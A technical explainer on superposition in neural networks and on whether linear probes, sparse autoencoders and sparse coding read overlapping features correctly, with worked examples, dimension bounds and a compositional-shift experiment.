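# Do interpretability tools trained on clean features still work on superposed ones?

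## Features, superposition and what counts as clean

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes mechanistic interpretability as the part that studies a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. One of its tools, the linear probe, is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one named concept from a network's internal state. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that state into parts without using labels. An explainer is a language model that describes what a part responds to. Experimenters can also add a steering direction to the internal state to change what the network does.

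Interpretability tools are easiest to trust when each part of a network's internal state represents one property. Researchers often build or test these tools on cases where that is true by design, or where they believe it is. But many researchers also think that trained networks store far more properties than they can keep separate, using directions that overlap. This is called superposition, and a tool that reads separate properties perfectly can misread overlapping ones.

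### Activations, neurons and directions

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the layer's activation. One can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. In some layers, each number passes through its own nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Researchers usually reserve the word "neuron" for the entries of these layers, because the nonlinearity makes their axes special. Elsewhere the axes are arbitrary. For example, a transformer's residual stream is the running sum that carries information from layer to layer. One could rotate its axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing what the model computes, so a single entry there has no particular reason to mean anything.

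A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this mentions a dog". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", but conceded that this is slightly circular. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) treat a feature more simply, as a function that assigns a number to every text, whether or not any model represents it.

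The linear representation hypothesis connects features to activations. It holds that each feature i has a fixed direction Wᵢ in activation space, and that the activation h is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the current value xᵢ of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

The features may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from feature values to activation, has to be linear. Some quantities in language models follow curves, and some concepts take up several dimensions, so the hypothesis does not cover everything. It also does not guarantee that a linear tool can read each feature back out, which is a separate claim that Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility.

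If every feature direction lay along a neuron's axis, interpreting a network would mostly mean reading off its neurons. Some neurons do seem to represent a single feature, and researchers call them monosemantic. Others, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation of polysemantic neurons to Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. It also reproduces the example that made the idea popular, a neuron in an image model that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

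Superposition is the standard explanation for such neurons. A space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with m. A network that uses nearly perpendicular directions can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions. However, these features interfere with each other, so when one is active, a reading along another's direction also changes slightly.

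### The toy model of 2022

In a real network nobody knows the true list of features, so Elhage and colleagues made up their own. Each input to their toy model is a list x of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number m of dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild it:

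x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The matrix WᵀW contains the inner product of every pair of directions, which is the amount by which one feature leaks into the reading of another. The bias b is added to each reading. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by an importance Iᵢ because some features help a network much more than others.

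Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. The linear version keeps the m most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis would. With the ReLU, a negative leak into another feature's reading does no harm when only one feature is active, because it is set to zero. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive leaks, though it reduces the real signals somewhat.

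How the trained network stores features depends on their sparsity. With five features in two dimensions and every feature active all the time, the two most important features get a dimension each and the network doesn't represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. Importance affects which features start sharing dimensions first. In a run with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features went into superposition early, and the most important ones kept their dedicated dimensions longest.

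The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why sparsity matters so much. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions and lose the ability to represent them together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the error for features that are either on or off, each on with probability p. Dropping one feature gives an error of p, while storing both gives 2p², because the network gets both features wrong when they are on together and neither wrong otherwise. Storing both is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and far better when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks on this case at each setting of sparsity and relative importance, and found that the strategy changed abruptly rather than gradually. They also derived closed-form losses for the candidate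 solutions and found that these cross, which they describe as a first-order phase change.

The features that shared dimensions formed surprisingly regular arrangements. The fraction of a dimension each feature gets is the squared length of its direction divided by the total squared overlap of all features, itself included, along that direction. In a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these fractions cluster at 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted). Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this regularity is peculiar to the toy model. Features that differ in importance, or that tend to occur together, distort the shapes.

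A variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which gives it proper neurons, had five neurons for ten features. All five neurons were monosemantic when features were active at least half the time, and all five were polysemantic when features were active 5 to 8% of the time. At densities in between, the same network had both kinds.

### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle is small enough to check by hand, and it contains most of the difficulty that the tools face. Put three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

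W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), W₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The inner product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5. This is the best arrangement available to the toy model when the features are equally important and equally sparse. With the bias set to zero, the readout for each feature is the ReLU of the inner product between the activation and that feature's direction.

| True values | Readings | After ReLU |
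|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the tool's answer is exact at any strength, whichever feature it is, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Validating the tool one feature at a time would therefore show perfect accuracy, even though three features share two dimensions.

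With two features fully active, each comes back at half strength. If their strengths differ, the weaker one disappears if it is at most half as strong as the other, as in the third row. When all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, so the activation is identical to that of an input with no active features. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can tell those two inputs apart.

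The two-feature failure is different because the activation still contains the information needed to recover the features. If we know the three directions, we can search for the non-negative values with the smallest total that reproduce each activation. For the second row, this search returns the correct values, (1, 1, 0), so the error in that row comes from the readout.

If the three features are independently on or off, each on 5% of the time, the triangle's expected error is still only about a twelfth of the error from storing two features cleanly and guessing the average for the third. Among inputs with any feature on, only about one in twenty has more than one on. But a real layer may have thousands of features. If a thousand features are each active 1% of the time, the average input has ten active at once, and the easy case of exactly one active feature almost never occurs.

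### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations in the hope of undoing superposition. It has an encoder, which turns the activation h into a long list z of mostly zero values, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

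Each entry of z is a latent. Its column in W_dec is the direction it contributes when it fires, and the columns together form the dictionary. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in h. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, so that training favours explanations with few of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers also fix the length of the decoder columns, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. Later versions often drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of latents to fire instead. The average number that fire on an input is called L0.

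The loss has no term for concepts or meaning, but researchers hope that if the activations are sparse sums of feature directions, reconstructing them from those same directions will give the lowest loss.

The encoder, like the toy model's readout, is a linear map with a bias and a ReLU, so it has the same trouble with the triangle. Even if training finds the three directions exactly and the encoder uses them too, an activation with features 1 and 2 fully on gives latents of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the rebuilt activation points the right way at half its proper length. Different encoder weights don't fix this. To read feature 1 correctly with or without a second feature, the weights for that latent would have to be perpendicular to both W₂ and W₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. So an SAE can have a perfect dictionary and still give wrong latent values.

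### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one of several things that can make a neuron polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition, and when a tool fails on one, superposition may not be the cause.

The simplest way for neurons to respond to several features without superposition is a rotation. Shi and colleagues take two features stored along the axes of two neurons and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere and a linear probe would read both perfectly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover every feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

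Features can also end up sharing a neuron by chance. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied networks wide enough to give each feature its own dimension. Random starting weights still placed several features on the same neuron, and regularisation or noise during training could keep them there.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity can give a neuron a high score for mixing concepts when it is only responding to a word form those concepts share. For example, a neuron that fires on river banks and on savings banks may be responding to the string "bank".

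The most sweeping challenge is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay of October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who worked on the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, and that the deep layers of InceptionV1, the image model behind many of the early examples, were muddled because of faults in the architecture and weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes most remaining mixtures to growth by association. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. The InceptionV1 result is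 strong evidence that those neurons did not have to be mixed. It is weaker evidence about how features lie in a language model's residual stream, where there are no neurons to inspect.

### What counts as clean

Researchers call features clean in at least three quite different circumstances, and a successful test means something different in each.

With **synthetic directions**, the experimenter chooses the feature directions and decides when each feature fires, as in the toy model, so any reading can be checked against the correct answer. "Clean" here means that the directions are known exactly, even if they overlap heavily, as the three directions of the triangle do. Synthetic features are best for isolating the effect of superposition, because the experimenter can increase the overlap while holding everything else fixed. However, they may not resemble real features, which need not be independent,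 equally common or linear.

The case that some neurons have one meaning became much stronger in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which apply a nonlinearity to each entry, are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron, taken separately) have one main role and another 7% have two related roles. These percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single role.

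The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined a larger Qwen model and grouped each neuron's activity by the computation it took part in. Most neurons had a single role or one that dominated, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. Neurons had most of their influence when they fired very strongly, in the top or bottom 3% of their range, and the descriptions were most precise there too.

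That last finding fits a result from the toy models. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute absolute values with more features than neurons, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with smaller ones. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from the primary feature, and the secondary features show up only in weaker activations. A person who labels the neuron from its top examples would call it clean. That may be good enough if the weak activations hardly matter to the model, but it might not be for a tool that has to interpret every activation.

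Whether a neuron looks clean also depends on whether one inspects its inputs or its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look mixed even though it adds the same name in both cases, and an automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

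That number suggests that, for individual neurons, the two-feature row of the table above is uncommon in practice. It is not evidence against superposition, because sparse features seldom fire together, so a neuron that served two unrelated features on different inputs would also rarely serve both at once.

**SAE latents treated as if they had one meaning** are the most convenient kind of clean feature, since a trained SAE supplies thousands of them for a real model. They are also the least certain to be clean. An SAE latent is itself the output of an interpretability tool, and researchers usually think it stands for one concept because the texts that activate it most strongly look alike to a person or a language model. Nobody has the true feature to compare it with. When researchers train an explainer on some latents and test it on others, a good score shows that the explainer has learned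 to describe latents, but not that the latents match the features the network uses. If a latent mixes two features or covers only part of one, any tool that uses it as the standard will inherit that flaw.

### What faithful transfer requires

Suppose a tool works on clean features and someone then points it at an ordinary activation, with many features active and overlapping. The tool transfers faithfully if it still does the following:

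- It reads the right feature. The direction or label belongs to the property it names, and not to a mixture or to something that merely tends to accompany that property.
- It reads the feature at the right time, firing when the feature is present and staying quiet when it's absent, whatever else is active. If the tool reports a strength, the strength should be right as well.
- It predicts what changing the feature does. If an experimenter adds or removes the direction, the network's behaviour changes in the way that the reading implies, without side effects on unrelated features.

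A tool can meet one of these requirements and miss another. It can read a feature's values without identifying the feature's true direction, and identifying the direction does not by itself show how the network uses it. Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions in a scale of six claims about a feature, from "some decoder can detect it" up to "this account predicts what the network does in situations it was not fitted to".

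The triangle readout has the right directions, so it meets the first requirement, but its timing is perfect only for single features and is unreliable for pairs. Editing has the same problem. Adding W₁ to an empty activation works perfectly, giving readings of exactly (1, 0, 0). But adding W₁ when feature 2 is already fully on lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.5, even though the edit was not aimed at feature 2. If a later layer reads its features in the same way, the network will behave as though feature 2 had weakened. Testing only on inputs with one feature would miss this problem too.

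A tool can fail to meet any of these requirements for reasons unrelated to overlap. A probe may have learned a cue that accompanied the concept in its training data, an explainer may write vague descriptions, or the new data may differ from the old. A lower score on real activations is therefore weak evidence that superposition caused the drop. Experiments are more informative if they vary only the overlap, or at least include a comparison in which features do not overlap and the other difficulties remain.

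## What a linear probe reads when features overlap

A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so we can write down exactly how overlapping features change its reading. This section uses the notation of Garg and colleagues. A layer has d dimensions and stores m features. Feature j has direction aⱼ and, on a given text, value zⱼ, so the activation is h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. (In the toy models above, W stood for the directions, x for the values and m for the number of dimensions.) The probe for feature i is a vector bᵢ, and its reading is the inner product of bᵢ and h.

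### Signal and interference

Since h is a sum, the reading is a sum too:

ẑᵢ = ⟨bᵢ, h⟩ = zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩

The first term is the signal. The second is the interference, which is the sum of every other feature's value times the inner product of its direction with the probe. When feature j is on, it raises the reading if that inner product is positive and lowers it if negative. Features that are off contribute nothing, even if their directions overlap heavily with the probe. Shi and colleagues add a third term, the inner product of the probe with the part of the activation that the listed features don't explain.

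To read feature i exactly on every input, a probe needs ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ = 1 and ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = 0 for every other j. The feature directions don't have to be perpendicular, and the probe doesn't have to point along its own feature's direction. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). A probe that uses a_cat reads 0.6 on a happy text with no cat in it. The probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) reads 1 for a cat and 0 for happiness, and (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so both readings are exact even though the features overlap heavily. A small drawback is that each of these probes has length 1.25, so it amplifies random noise by a quarter.

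A probe can read a feature accurately even when it is almost perpendicular to that feature's direction. Garg and colleagues show this by starting with nearly perpendicular vectors, then adding one large shared vector to all the feature directions and a different shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. The feature directions become almost parallel to one another, but the readings are still accurate. This construction only works with long vectors. If all directions and probes have lengths close to one, an accurate probe has to point roughly along its feature. A good probe score is therefore weak evidence about the feature's direction unless we also know something about the lengths.

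When features outnumber dimensions, no set of probes can remove all the interference. If one scales every probe so that its signal term is exactly zᵢ, the average squared inner product between a probe and another feature's direction is at least

(m − d) / (d(m − 1))

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a short proof of this classical bound. For the triangle it equals 1/4, so the interference from one active feature is typically half as large as the signal for any choice of probes. The scaling matters because shrinking a probe reduces the signal along with the interference.

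### Stored linearly, read linearly

The linear representation hypothesis describes how a network stores features, not how easily a probe, or a neuron in the next layer, can read them. Garg and colleagues define linear accessibility as the further claim that each feature has a fixed probe whose reading stays within some tolerance ε of the feature's true value on every text of interest. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote as though linear representation guaranteed linear accessibility.

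A linear probe can read a feature poorly even when the representation is perfectly linear. In the earlier example, two on-off features are stored in opposite directions in one dimension, so h = z₁ − z₂. If each feature is on 1% of the time, a readout with a ReLU explains about 99% of the variance in each feature, as Shi and colleagues calculate. The best linear readout explains 50%, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe therefore does not show that a feature is missing from the activation.

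If a probe only has to detect whether feature 1 is on, the rule "h is above one half" is right on every input except those where both features are on. Most probes in interpretability are classifiers of this kind, and the difference between estimating a feature's value and detecting its presence becomes very large in bigger examples.

### How many dimensions linear reading needs

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs for probes to read every feature's value to within ε when at most k features are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. A designer may choose all the directions and probes, but the same choice must work for every such combination of features.

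Work by Candès, Donoho and others on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, showed in 2006 that a non-linear decoder can recover the features exactly from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. The decoder uses the same kind of search that recovered the two active features in the triangle. When the feature directions are random and there are enough dimensions, two different sparse lists can't produce the same activation, and the search finds the right one.

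Linear probes need more. Garg and colleagues prove that they require at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that order k² log m is enough. Here are the three formulas for a million features, using natural logarithms and setting all hidden constants to one:

| Decoder | Formula | 10 active | 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 115 | 920 |
| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
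| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 1,400 | 138,000 |

These numbers illustrate how the requirements grow, but they aren't thresholds, because the true constants are unknown or large and depend on ε. In all three formulas, the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so a layer can hold exponentially many features that linear probes can still read. It grows much faster with the number of features active at once. With ten times as many active features, the non-linear decoder needs about eight times as many dimensions, and the linear ones need 40 to 100 times as many.

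A random construction shows that order k² log m dimensions are enough for a fixed error ε. Suppose every direction has random entries of ±1/√d. The inner product of two directions is then an average of d random signs, so it is very unlikely to be far from zero. With order k² log m/ε² dimensions, all pairs are very likely to have inner products below ε/k in magnitude. If each direction is used as its own probe, at most k active features interfere, each by less than ε/k, so the total interference is less than ε.

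It is harder to prove that linear probes need this many dimensions, because a probe can differ from its feature's direction, so showing that some directions overlap is not enough. Garg and colleagues study the table of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ between probes and feature directions. This m × m table has rank at most d, because the probes and directions are d-dimensional vectors, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon implies that if the rank is too low, some off-diagonal entry is larger than ε/k in absolute value. One such entry is not enough to break the readings, so they apply the theorem to every subset of about m/4k features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem on graphs then guarantees enough interfering pairs that at least one probe has large inner products with 2k other features. At least k of these inner products have the same sign.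 When exactly those k features are active, their contributions shift the probe's reading by more than ε, even though the probe's own feature is off.

The same argument covers probes that only detect whether a feature is on. Adding a threshold, a bias or a ReLU after the linear step doesn't change the order of the bound. The ReLU helped a lot in the one-dimensional example, but it failed when both features were on, and the bound is for probes that must be correct on every combination of k features.

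The theorem's lower bound does not directly cover the 100-active column. It holds for tolerances above √5·k^1.5/√m, which is 0.07 for ten active features but 2.2 for a hundred, more than the whole range of the values. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction minor because they have in mind k of about log m, or 14 for a million features. With a tolerance of 0.25, the theorem covers up to 23 active features, where the formula gives about 1,800 dimensions. Probes that handle 100 active features must also handle 23, so this is a weaker lower bound for 100. The upper bound is also loose at 100. With the constants from the proof and a tolerance of one half, the random construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than the million it would take to give each feature its own. For ten active features it needs about 22,000.

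### An idealised calculation

In a simple example, 16,384 features each have a random direction of length one in 768 dimensions, and 34 of them are active at strength 1. A linear probe reads each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. The sizes come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a synthetic benchmark for testing sparse autoencoders. The example is otherwise simpler than the benchmark, where some features fire far more often than others, strengths vary, and an optimisation step pushes the directions slightly apart.

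The inner product of two random directions averages zero and has variance 1/768. The reading of an inactive feature sums 34 of these inner products, so it has a standard deviation of √(34/768), or about 0.21, around its true value of zero. The readings of active features vary by nearly the same amount around 1.

The obvious threshold is 0.5. An inactive feature's reading must be 2.4 standard deviations above its mean to cross that threshold, which happens about 0.9% of the time under a normal distribution. With 16,350 inactive features, this produces roughly 140 false positives alongside 34 true positives, so about four in five detections are wrong.

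Someone who tested these probes one at a time might not notice the problem. Each probe is right on about 99% of inputs because its feature is nearly always off and the probe usually reads it as off, but a probe that never fired would be right on 99.8%. As with the triangle, testing on inputs with a single active feature would also hide the problem, because the interference then has a standard deviation of only 0.036.

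### Why a trained probe does much better

Part of the failure comes from the threshold. Raising it to 0.75 without changing the directions increases F1 from 0.32 to 0.90, leaving about three false firings and about four missed features per input. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense when false firings and misses are equally likely to arise, but there are almost 500 inactive features for every active one. A probe trained on realistic data learns a stricter threshold because its feature is rare.

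One might expect a better direction to help even more. Borobia and colleagues give the formula for the probe with the least total squared interference, which is

bᵢ = Σ⁻¹aᵢ / (aᵢᵀΣ⁻¹aᵢ)

where Σ is the sum of aⱼaⱼᵀ over all features. It tilts the probe away from parts of the space where many features are crowded together. With random directions there are hardly any crowded parts. In the example, this optimal probe lowers the standard deviation of the interference only from 0.210 to about 0.205. When all features fire equally often and independently, the choice of direction makes very little difference.

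This changes when some features fire much more often than others. Suppose 100 of the 16,384 features supply half of all the activity, so that each input has 17 of these common features on and 17 of the others. A probe for a rare feature can be perpendicular to all 100 common directions and still keep about 87% of the squared length of the feature's own direction. This removes the interference from the common features, and the remaining interference has a standard deviation of 0.16. With a threshold of 0.65, the probes for the rare features together make about 0.6 errors per input, compared with about five for plain projection with a threshold of 0.75. Training finds such probes because it weights each source of interference by how often it occurs in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's trained probes, which a later section compares with sparse autoencoders, reached a mean F1 of 0.974 on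 the benchmark's more frequent features.

Correlations between features can also help a probe, but less dependably. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can share similar directions because they usually occur together. Interference from December then helps a probe for Christmas. The same probe may have trouble with "Christmas in July", an example of the unseen combinations covered in the next section.

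Linear probes still estimate values poorly in the equal-firing example. Shi and colleagues compare two linear readouts for features that vary independently and equally. By their formulas, projecting onto each feature's own direction gives a squared error about 21 times the feature's variance, far worse than always guessing the average. The best linear readout still leaves about 95% of the variance unexplained. It improves on projection mainly by shrinking every reading towards the average, which doesn't help separate active features from inactive ones. The same activations therefore allow an F1 of 0.90 for detecting whether a feature is present, but linear readouts recover almost nothing about its strength. An evaluation that reports only detection or only strength estimation could give the wrong impression of the other.

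Learned directions interfere with each other somewhat more than random ones do. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP layers of a hybrid model. Even with the best linear probes, the average squared interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, while random directions of the same number and dimension came within 0.05% of it. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the real model learned. However, that comparison used only one pair of models, and a sparse autoencoder's directions may not be the ones the model uses.

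Being near the minimum doesn't guarantee readable features either. Borobia and colleagues point out that one can reach it exactly by assigning several features to each of a set of perpendicular directions. Features that share a direction are impossible to tell apart.

### Typical inputs instead of the worst ones

The lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to the worst combination of active features, which is very far from typical in the 16,384-feature example. Switching on the 34 features whose directions have the largest positive inner products with a given probe would produce a false reading of about 3.9, nearly four times the strength of a real firing. A random set of 34 gives false readings of about 0.2 in either direction. If k random overlaps of size 1/√d all have the same sign, they add up to about k/√d, but if their signs are mixed, the total is nearer √k/√d. To keep the total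 below a fixed tolerance, the number of dimensions must grow like k² when the signs match, but only like k when they are mixed.

Vompa turned this into a guarantee in September 2026. Fix any set of k active features, with strengths of at most 1, and draw all the feature directions independently at random. If there is no other noise and

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, projecting onto each feature's own direction reads all m features to within ε. The number of dimensions grows like k log m. The proof bounds the chance that a single reading goes wrong, which falls exponentially with d, and adds up these chances over all the features.

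For a million features with 100 active, a tolerance of one half and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 15,000 dimensions. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a billion raises that only to about 28,000. The random construction in the proof by Garg and colleagues needed 2.2 million for the same tolerance. The k² enters when failure must be ruled out entirely.

The formula is conservative. It gives a sufficient number of dimensions, but fewer may also work. For the 16,384-feature example, it gives about 3,600 dimensions for a 5% chance of failure. The example has only 768, so the 140 false firings don't contradict the formula. The success of trained probes doesn't contradict it either, because the guarantee covers only plain projection. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials at each of many settings, with up to 24 active features in up to 512 dimensions. A sharper estimate based on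 the normal distribution came close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare.

The lower bound still holds, because it covers every combination of active features, while the guarantee allows some combinations to fail. But the typical case is arguably a better guide to how a probe performs on ordinary inputs, because worst-case tests can be too strict to be informative. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before some feature can't be read by any linear rule with a threshold, for at least one combination. All 40 released sets of directions reached that point with 13 to 45 active features, earlier than random directions did. But at the numbers of active latents people use, the test ruled out essentially every feature, even for random directions, so it is little help in estimating how often a probe would fail in practice.

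Vompa's theorem assumes that feature directions are unrelated to which features are active together, so how far its reassurance extends to real models depends on whether this holds in them. With random directions, only a tiny, arbitrary fraction of feature combinations are harmful. In a trained network, related features may well have similar directions and tend to occur on the same texts, so that their interference adds up instead of cancelling. A network could also do better than random by separating features that would otherwise interfere with each other. Borobia and colleagues found results both better and worse than random in small networks with 400 dimensions and 800 features. With a loss based on the fourth power of the error, even the least readable feature stayed readable with up to ten active features, compared with eight for random directions. With ordinary squared error, the least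 readable feature failed with only two active. Nobody has measured which of these cases a language model's features resemble, and Vompa describes the link to language models as speculative.

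## Why probes and sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of features

The "Christmas in July" example is a compositional shift, in which known features occur together in combinations absent from the training data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around such a shift, comparing linear probes, sparse autoencoders and an older method called sparse coding on the same inputs.

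### The experiment

The data are synthetic. Each input has m features, of which k are active (ten in most runs), with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. A random matrix A, whose columns are the feature directions, turns the list of strengths z into an activation h = Az. In the main runs, m ranges from 50 to 10,000 and h has about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, which should be just enough for a non-linear decoder. That comes to 47 for 100 features and about 139 for 10,000.

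The task is to decide whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5, and no other feature affects the answer. In the training data, whenever feature 1 is active, the other active features all come from the first half of the list. Features from the second half also occur in training, but only when feature 1 is off. The test inputs always combine feature 1 with nine features from the second half, which never happens in training. Guessing scores 0.5, because feature 1 is above the threshold half the time.

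Each method turns the activation into a list of estimated feature strengths, called a code. Barin Pacela and colleagues then train the same kind of logistic classifier on every method's codes, so differences in accuracy come from the codes. For the linear-probe baseline, the codes are linear functions of the activation, so the final classification rule is linear too.

### Three features in two dimensions

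The smallest version of the experiment has three features in two dimensions, with at most two features on at once. We can use the triangle from the first section, with directions a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). The training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the test uses the pair (1, 3).

A linear probe can be perfect on the training pairs. The vector b = (1, 0.577) has inner products of 1, 0 and −1 with the three directions, so its reading is z₁ − z₃. With features 1 and 2 on, the reading is z₁. With features 2 and 3 on, the reading is never above zero, so the probe correctly answers no. This is the only perfect linear rule, because the (1, 2) inputs fill the area on both sides of its boundary, and tilting the boundary would misclassify some of them.

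On the withheld pair, feature 3 lowers the reading, so the probe fires only if z₁ is greater than z₃ + 0.5. This happens on a quarter of the inputs where it should fire. Accuracy drops from 100% to 62.5%, and every error is a miss. If feature 1 stood for something dangerous, these misses would be worse than false alarms.

The linear probe fails on new combinations because the correct boundary bends. In the space of the three feature strengths, the boundary z₁ = 0.5 is a flat plane. In the two-dimensional activation space, it becomes two line segments that meet at half of a₁. The segment parallel to a₂ is the boundary for inputs with feature 2 on, and the segment parallel to a₃ is the boundary for inputs with feature 3 on. The training data cover only the first segment, which a straight line fits perfectly. If the label depended on feature 2 instead, the training data would cover both segments,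 and Barin Pacela and colleagues show that a linear probe then does badly even on pairs seen in training.

They also derive the accuracy on the withheld pair from the angles between the directions. Their formulas are simpler if we write the reading as z₁ − cz₃, where c measures the interference. Accuracy is 1 − c/2 for c up to 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(8c) beyond that, so it approaches chance as c grows. In their example, a₁ is twice as long as the other directions. With the triangle's angles, this halves c to 1/2 and gives 75% accuracy.

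These failures occur even though the activation contains the information needed to recover the features. Each of the three pairs occupies its own third of the plane, so a decoder could identify the active pair from the activation's position, then solve two equations for the two strengths.

### Solving for each input

Sparse coding does this without checking the pairs one by one, which would be impossible with thousands of features. Given the dictionary A, it looks for the non-negative strengths ẑ that minimise

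½‖h − Aẑ‖² + λ(ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ + … + ẑₘ)

Sparse coding minimizes essentially the same loss as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. An SAE learns one set of encoder weights for all inputs, while sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem for each input.

Barin Pacela and colleagues solve it with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. It starts with every strength at zero and repeats four steps:

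1. Compute the residual h − Aẑ, the part of the activation that the current strengths leave unexplained.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with each feature direction, multiply it by a step size η, and add the result to that feature's strength.
3. Subtract ηλ from every strength and replace negative values with zero.
4. Begin the next round a little further along in the direction of the latest change.

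The fourth step only makes the method faster. The objective is convex, so the iteration can't get stuck in a poor local solution.

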